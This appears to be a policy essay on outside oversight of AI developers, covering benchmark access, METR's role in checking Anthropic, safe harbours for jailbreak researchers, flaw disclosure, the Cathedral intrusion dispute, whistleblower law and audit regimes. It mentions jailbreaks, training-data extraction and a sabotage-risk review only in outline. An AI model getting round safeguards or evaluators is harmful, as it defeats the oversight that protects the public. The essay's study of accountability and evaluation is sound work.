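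There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, and one of its researchers said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. But a developer that has the answers can benefit from them without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The Decoder quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. Glazer added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems it was holding back.

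Epoch AI planned to use this held-out set of 50 problems as its main safeguard. Besiroglu had described the set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI explained in a fuller account that it was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. OpenAI could in theory pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also so small that a model able to solve 25% of such problems would usually score anywhere from 13% to 37%. The test would therefore reveal a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss a modest advantage.

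Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It kept taking OpenAI's money and was already working on a harder set of problems for the company. That seems defensible, because good problems are expensive to write. The secrecy was harder to defend, because if people had known in November that OpenAI had most of the answers, they could have treated its December score with suitable caution.

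### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company let embedded evaluators verify its safety practices. Amodei gave METR as an example and compared the idea to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" in the subtitle, for three reasons:

1. METR has close personal and financial ties to Anthropic.
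2. It has too few staff.
3. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre, Constellation. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for accountants.

The financial ties are less direct. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, even though METR would never resell them. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that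 the funder expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind AEF-1, many of which share funders and former colleagues with AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell had evaluators with the same connections. Defenders might answer that some donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have sold theirs, but Bak-Coleman replies that the public will judge the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

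METR's best defence against these concerns is its published work. In November it publicly doubted that Anthropic's models had still been below the company's early warning threshold in July, and in a second report that day it disclosed how heavily Anthropic had redacted the evidence. An evaluator that wanted only to please its friends would have left both out. But nobody can tell what METR would have written without these ties, and METR itself says that the need for good relations with companies has affected its judgement before.

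It is also unclear which way these ties would bias METR. Many people in this circle, including the donors, think that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a shared outlook might lead METR to overstate a danger as easily as to excuse a friend. Gyges's criticism concerns the second kind of bias. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The review would have a modest cost and be more convincing than METR's own opinion of what a reasonable outsider would think.

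Gyges's second premise is that METR has about 35 employees, only a few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. When Gyges wrote, METR was already assessing how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. That one question took roughly half a person-year of work, and at that rate METR could not monitor the whole company.

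An evaluator doesn't need to examine every decision to find violations of a safety policy. Suppose Anthropic made 1,000 decisions that its safety policy covers, and 50 of them broke the policy. An evaluator who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A small team could do that in a few months if it could draw the sample from a complete list. If Anthropic chose the 60, the calculation would not apply. More staff would help with harder questions, and Accenture can supply them, but the evaluation would then lose the financial independence that METR has tried to keep.

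The third premise, which Gyges considers the least important, may be the strongest. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they become too troublesome, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. An open break is unlikely, because Anthropic has publicly promised to let evaluators in and people would ask why it had changed its mind. This public pressure does less to prevent small refusals, such as Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

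METR would accept part of Gyges's conclusion. In the statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude or claimed to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity nine days after Gyges, also thought it was premature to talk of verifying and auditing. Companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. On this view, evaluators are useful mainly because they bring out evidence the public would not otherwise see.

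So Gyges is right that METR does not oversee Anthropic the way a supervisor oversees a bank. METR's work still has some value as a check, since it publicly contradicted the company on a question that mattered. The three premises also do not support Gyges's further accusation that Amodei made the comparison to sabotage real regulation, because Amodei might simply have overestimated what a voluntary arrangement can do. Gyges would have preferred Anthropic to sign a contract giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract might have let METR insist on finishing its check of the computing power.

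## Researchers who have no contract with the developer

METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access. A university researcher with an ordinary chatbot subscription has less to lose, because the developer did not choose the researcher, set the questions or require a promise of secrecy. But the developer can still close the account, and its terms of service may let it do so because of the research itself.

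### What outsiders find, and what gets in their way

Outside researchers try methods that a developer's own team may not have thought of, partly because there are so many of these researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that they found in released models. For example, some safeguards failed in languages that were rare in the training data, and some developers' services for customising a model could also remove its safeguards.

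Outsiders can also ask questions that no developer would pay to have answered. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The company warned users in its terms of service that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

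In 2024, the terms of most leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and some bans also covered the researcher's credit card and email address.

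Because of these bans, researchers favoured Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account, and some chose milder topics to avoid trouble. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted safer conditions for their own work. The conversations did not include anyone who had given up such research, so they may understate the problem.

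The legal danger is harder to judge because it is unclear how far two US laws apply to someone who tricks a chatbot. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI has accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence, but it did so while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, so the case is not typical of research.

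### Three kinds of protection

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from account bans and legal action. Suppose a researcher plans 500 attempts to get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, and the developer's automatic filter closes the account after 40. A legal safe harbour would stop the developer from suing, but the study would still end after 40 attempts. A technical safe harbour would keep the account open or get it restored. Neither would help a researcher who could not afford the other 460 attempts or who wanted to test an unreleased model. That researcher would need guaranteed access, which researchers now mostly get by contract, on the developer's terms.

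Longpre and colleagues proposed the first two protections in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting them. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect people's privacy, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period. In return, the developer would not sue them or penalise their accounts, and it could not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that judgement for themselves.

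Longpre and colleagues would base the protection on what people do, not on who they say they are, so a criminal posing as a researcher would lose it by selling a working attack or ignoring the rules. This test works for lawsuits, which come after the conduct, but a developer has to decide about a suspicious account immediately. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the accounts they approve. The developer could also suspend first and offer an appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer. An appeal seems the better starting point, since vetting would favour people at well-connected institutions and might have excluded an artist like Southen.

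A developer that promises not to sue researchers can waive only its own claims and cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy, and it does not clearly cover research on matters such as bias or harmful advice.

### Who offers what in 2026

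*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Most legal protections covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. The brief named Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic as partial exceptions. OpenAI had widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, and Anthropic had begun paying for some kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) after the proposal came out.

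Newer evidence mostly concerns where researchers can send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, using forms viewed between July 2025 and January 2026. The table combines its findings with those of the two earlier studies, so some of the legal terms may have changed.

| Developer | Legal protection | Reports and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model issues research" and some academic safety research; the boundaries are unclear | Pays for security flaws; takes reports of harmful content on a separate form |
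| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith (2024) | Accepts anonymous security reports; pays for certain serious jailbreaks, by invitation |
| Google | Security research | Accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its reward programme; sends harmful content elsewhere |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | Pays for security flaws |
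| Cohere | Permits stress tests and adversarial attacks, with no explicit legal promise | Expects researchers to disclose flaws responsibly |

None of these studies describes a developer that promises not to close researchers' accounts. An invitation-only programme also gives some of the power to choose critics back to the developer.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability programmes for Anthropic and others, released standard wording that any organisation can adopt. HackerOne (2026) says the wording gives clear authorisation and legal protection to people who test AI systems in good faith. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, it also covers people who study safety problems and other unexpected behaviour, which earlier promises of legal protection often left out. The framework is voluntary, so it protects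 researchers only if the developer whose system they are testing has adopted it.

### From a private report to a public one

Protection from lawsuits does not tell a researcher what to do with a flaw. Publishing it at once could help criminals, while telling only the developer might mean that nothing happens. Software security has a long-standing compromise, coordinated disclosure, and several groups want to adapt it to AI. It would work roughly as follows:

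1. The researcher privately tells the developer which model and version has the flaw, how to reproduce it, and how often it appears.
2. The developer acknowledges the report and says whether it accepts that there is a problem.
3. The developer gets an agreed time to fix it, usually 90 days.
4. The researcher publishes the finding, leaving out details that would still be dangerous.
5. Other developers whose models may have the same flaw receive a warning, preferably soon after step 1, so that they have time to fix it too.

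In 2023, researchers including Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, some of which contained personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. A year afterwards, according to Stanford HAI's summary of a workshop, Carlini said that AI still had no standard procedure for reporting flaws, and that he generally just wrote a paper and posted it online. It was also unclear whom to tell when a flaw also affected every company that had built a product on the model.

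Fixing a model is also less clear-cut than fixing ordinary software. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 12 of 40 attempts, and after a repair the developer reports no successes in 20. If the true success rate had only fallen to 10%, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row (0.9²⁰). With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes would be negligible. Researchers and developers need to agree on how many attempts are enough to test a repair, or they may argue about whether the flaw still exists.

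*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many co-authors, proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that system, and a demonstration version is online. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher, the site directs those cases to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to a choice of developers, security agencies and public databases.

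The existing forms are more cumbersome. The form used by MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several models has to fill in a different form for each developer. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their rivals, even when the same flaw probably affects them. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models and each company would need 60 days to fix it. If the researcher tells only one company and publishes on day 90, the other three learn about it at the same time as criminals and remain exposed until day 150. If the researcher tells all four on the first day, they can all have a fix by day 60. The Frontier Model Forum announced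 in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to warn everyone, but each additional recipient could leak the flaw. Its designers reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally. They consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. The designers have not yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

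Even in ordinary software, flaws reported privately can go unfixed for a long time. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of flaws in products built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other software. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that all five flaws the firm had identified publicly had fixes, while many it had reported privately did not. This could mean that publicity makes companies act, or only that the firm waited for a fix before going public. Older research on software vendors, cited in the FLARE-AI paper, suggests that disclosure speeds up repairs.

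### Anthropic and Cathedral

Companies and researchers can agree on these principles and still disagree about whether someone followed them. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and reached some business contacts and basic account records, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the AI systems' code or the model weights.

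According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not truthfully disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

The rules that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would narrow the argument. Under them, researchers should test only the systems the programme covers, and if they come across other people's data they should stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. Anthropic has said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This does not show that Cathedral broke the rules, since even a careful researcher needs time to confirm a flaw and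 write it up. An independent reviewer would want to know when Cathedral first saw private data, what it opened after that, and whether its report matched Anthropic's logs, but none of this information is public.

Cathedral got in through business software that other companies supplied, and Anthropic's bounty could not waive those suppliers' right to object. A researcher who relies on one company's safe harbour may therefore have no protection against another company whose product is connected to the first company's systems.

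Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral's draft report described a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences of America's most vulnerable technology, and called this a wake-up call for American companies. Access to sales and personnel records was limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. But Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation, thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

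Both companies had reasons to favour their own version of the incident. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its services, so an alarming story was good advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to make the incident sound minor.

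Researchers who exaggerate should still keep their legal protection. A developer can answer an inflated claim in public, as Anthropic did, but a rule against exaggeration would let it withdraw protection from anyone whose conclusions it disliked. Concealing what one did inside a company's systems is much more serious, because the company needs a complete account to repair the damage. If Cathedral did this, as Anthropic alleges, it did not deserve a safe harbour, however useful its findings were. A neutral panel could settle such disputes by comparing both sides' records in confidence. One did so on a small scale at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, when it ruled on disputed reports of flaws in an AI model.

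### Employees who speak out

Employees can describe things that researchers with only public access don't see, such as unreleased models and arguments about whether to release them. They are not contracted to evaluate their employer, and some of their employment contracts have discouraged them from criticising it at all.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing secret, so a former employee who said only "I think they rush their safety tests" could break it without breaking a confidentiality clause. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such clauses, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from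 its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to prevent criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last request is the hardest to accept, because a worried employee may misjudge what is safe to reveal. But if staff had no last resort, a company could ignore every internal complaint and keep it secret.

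Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Contracts cannot prevent these employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 protects a wider range of reports than the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials, which covers only suspected violations of law.

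SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a biosecurity tester and a sales manager see the same alarming result, the law protects the tester who reports the danger but generally not the sales manager. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

European law is broader in both respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors and former staff. People may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. They must still reasonably believe that someone is breaking the law, so the directive may not cover reports of a danger that no rule forbids. Anthropic's American staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, since federal law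 forbids listed companies to punish employees who report fraud against shareholders. That could protect an employee who reported that the company had misled investors about safety.

Resigning can be expensive even without a gagging clause. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, gave up his shares to do so, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He posted warnings that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

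Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic can criticise it without leaving. It also makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee. Both insiders agree that the danger is serious, but neither has given outsiders a test result or a document to check. An employee who released one would take a greater legal risk than one who only voiced concern, and in California would be safer sending it to the attorney general than posting it online.

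## What the law requires and what rests on consent

Most outside evaluation of AI models happens because the developer agreed to it. California, for example, lets employees report a dangerous model to the attorney general, but it does not require developers to let outside evaluators test models for danger. The European Union and a few American states now enforce parts of the process with fines, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. None of these laws entitles the public to see the full results.

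### When the developer says no

If a developer refuses an evaluator's request for the complete log of safety tests on a new model, the evaluator's options depend on how it got access.

| Basis of access | Who can withdraw it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The developer, at any time | The evaluator can stop work and, if its confidentiality terms allow, tell readers why |
| Contract | Either side, on the terms they agreed | A claim for breach, if the contract promised that access |
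| Public commitment | The company that made it | Criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit if the company misled customers or investors |
| Legal duty | The legislature, or a court that strikes down the law | A fine or an order, if the authorities act |

Anthropic invited METR to review its 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions, though it did not have to share either. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and it did not expect its methods to work against a developer that tried to game the review.

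A contract helps the evaluator only if it gives the evaluator a right to access as well as a duty of confidentiality. Even then, if the developer refused access, an unpaid evaluator would have trouble proving what it had lost, and suing would probably end its work with that developer.

Public commitments are often vague. Charnock and colleagues list the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, among the agreements that cover external evaluation. The companies promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

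Developers cannot opt out of a legal duty, though they can lobby against it or challenge it in court, as xAI did with California's training data law. However, evaluators do not always have the right to enforce a developer's duty. Illinois law requires developers to give auditors access, but only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

### California makes some promises binding

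California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. With each new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require them to use outside evaluators.

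SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to let outside evaluators test every major model for 20 business days. Giving them only five would break the law. If the developer commits only to "consider" outside testing, it could give them five days or none. It can also replace the first wording with the second, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore encourages developers to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

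SB 53's rules on redaction are stricter than those in the contracts that evaluators have signed. A developer may redact a document that the law requires it to publish only when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Broader commercial confidentiality is not a permitted reason. To remove an embarrassing failure rate, a developer would have to argue that the rate was a trade secret or that publishing it would be dangerous.

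These rules did not cover METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because SB 53 did not require METR to publish it. Anthropic therefore did not have to give the public the explanation that the law requires for a redacted framework.

California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before the bill became law. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have taken effect in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

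New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners wanted mandatory audits there too, but the provision did not make it into the final law. As in California and Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Illinois requires an audit

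*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Daniel Didech, one of its House sponsors, said that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits (My Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Later amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

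Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same size thresholds as California's law. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so some of the first reports may not be public until 2029.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that governs safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that scores above 80% on a virology test. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and kept the promise, but does not have to assess whether 80% was a sensible limit. It must, however, assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading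 statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could therefore argue that it should compare a developer's public risk claims with the private evidence, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's wording about the pace of its research.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for Gujarat's pollution audits. Illinois also requires that the fee not depend on the result and that neither side have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, this would rule out Goodfire as Anthropic's auditor but not as OpenAI's. Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic is less clear, because the law does not define "financial interest" and their joint business selling services built on Claude is not the same as owning shares.

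The developer must give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend its findings.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, the methods and information behind the audit, and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the law does not entitle them to the unredacted report even if they ask. The law nevertheless exempts any unredacted report in their possession from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected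 that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Illinois copied California's grounds for redaction and its duty to explain redactions. The Illinois law lets developers impose security rules on auditors to protect "confidential business information", but it does not list such information as a ground for redacting the report. This limit is useful in principle, but the law has no procedure for disputing a redaction and does not give the auditor a right to tell readers that the developer removed too much. The attorney general could argue that an over-redacted report was not the "compliant document" the law requires, but would first have to suspect over-redaction without having seen the missing passages.

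The fines for failing to have an audit are small, at up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least $1 million, so a developer might lose no money by skipping it and paying the first fine. Companies about to sell shares or trying to win government contracts would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

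### Europe can demand access

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand technical access to the model, including its source code.

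The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times what Illinois could fine it for a first missed audit. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. No American state gives its officials comparable powers to examine a model themselves.

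Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Experts appointed by the Commission could therefore say less in public than most evaluators, even though they would see more. The duty has the same exceptions as the Trade Secrets Directive, including the one for revealing misconduct. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document it holds and go to court over a refusal. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

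The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but not to use outside testers. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search found no one suitable. Under the Code, they should also give some independent evaluators free access after release, not sue those who test in good faith, and not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

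According to Charnock and colleagues, the "appropriate" access signatories owe these evaluators can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A signatory therefore has considerable room to argue that it has done enough.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it was published. But a company that does not sign must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. Leaving the Code would therefore invite closer scrutiny from a regulator that can impose large fines, so signing is a stronger commitment than most voluntary ones.

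Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model and attach any reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A private contract can therefore keep an evaluator's findings from the regulator at this stage. The Commission could then demand the information under Article 91, but only if it knew the information existed.

### Who gets the full report

| Rule | Who outside the company sees the unredacted findings | What the authorities receive | What the public receives | Who can contest a redaction |
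|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation | The Commission and its experts | Everything they obtain | What the Commission decides to release | Anyone can request documents and appeal a refusal |
| EU Code of Practice | The evaluator | Its report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow | A summary, if managing the risk requires one | The Commission, by demanding the original |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; no audit required | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The attorney general, by seeking a penalty |
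| Illinois's SB 315 | The auditor | The redacted report | The redacted report and a summary | The attorney general, by seeking a penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; no audit required | No audit report | No audit report | No audit report to contest |

In Illinois, the auditor is the only party outside the company with an automatic right to the full report. State legislators who wanted to read the missing parts would be in much the same position as the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report and did not get it.

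### The White House Accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside auditing is an accord, not a law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

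The committee is the only recipient the Accord specifies for the auditors' findings, and the four layers do not include publication or a report to the government. Reporting to the committee could still be useful, because directors can overrule executives and, once warned by an auditor, would find it harder to say later that they hadn't known. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company could therefore pass even if its designers' intentions were unwise.

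The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

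Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the auditor deadline without hiring anyone new. Because the Accord accepts an "evaluator", Anthropic could name METR or Accenture, and OpenAI could name any of its four embedded evaluators. The other signers may have more to do, but even for them, the pledge specifies little about how much access the auditor must have or whether it can publish.

A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) also describes self-policing as part of the message. The task force followed up within about two months, and public deadlines make it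 easier for journalists to ask which companies met them. A company that openly refused to hire an auditor would face only political pressure, but one that falsely claimed to have hired one might also face a claim for deceiving customers or investors.

A developer also could not use the Accord to avoid the audit in Illinois. SB 315 lets companies comply through a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The Accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it does not commit anyone to doing so.

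Government reviews of advanced models also rest on companies' consent. In June, Trump signed an order requiring that a framework for voluntary reviews be ready by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, and that major developers had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Unless the terms are published, the public cannot tell what a company has accepted or refused in deciding whether to take part.

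### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large American banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since both spend long periods inside a company, read its records and question its staff. Their legal positions are very different. American law gives bank examiners and the agencies they work for:

- **Compelled access.** Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.
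- **Sanctions.** A regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, remove its executives and begin the process of ending its deposit insurance.
- **Protection from dismissal by the bank.** Examiners work for the regulator, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them home.
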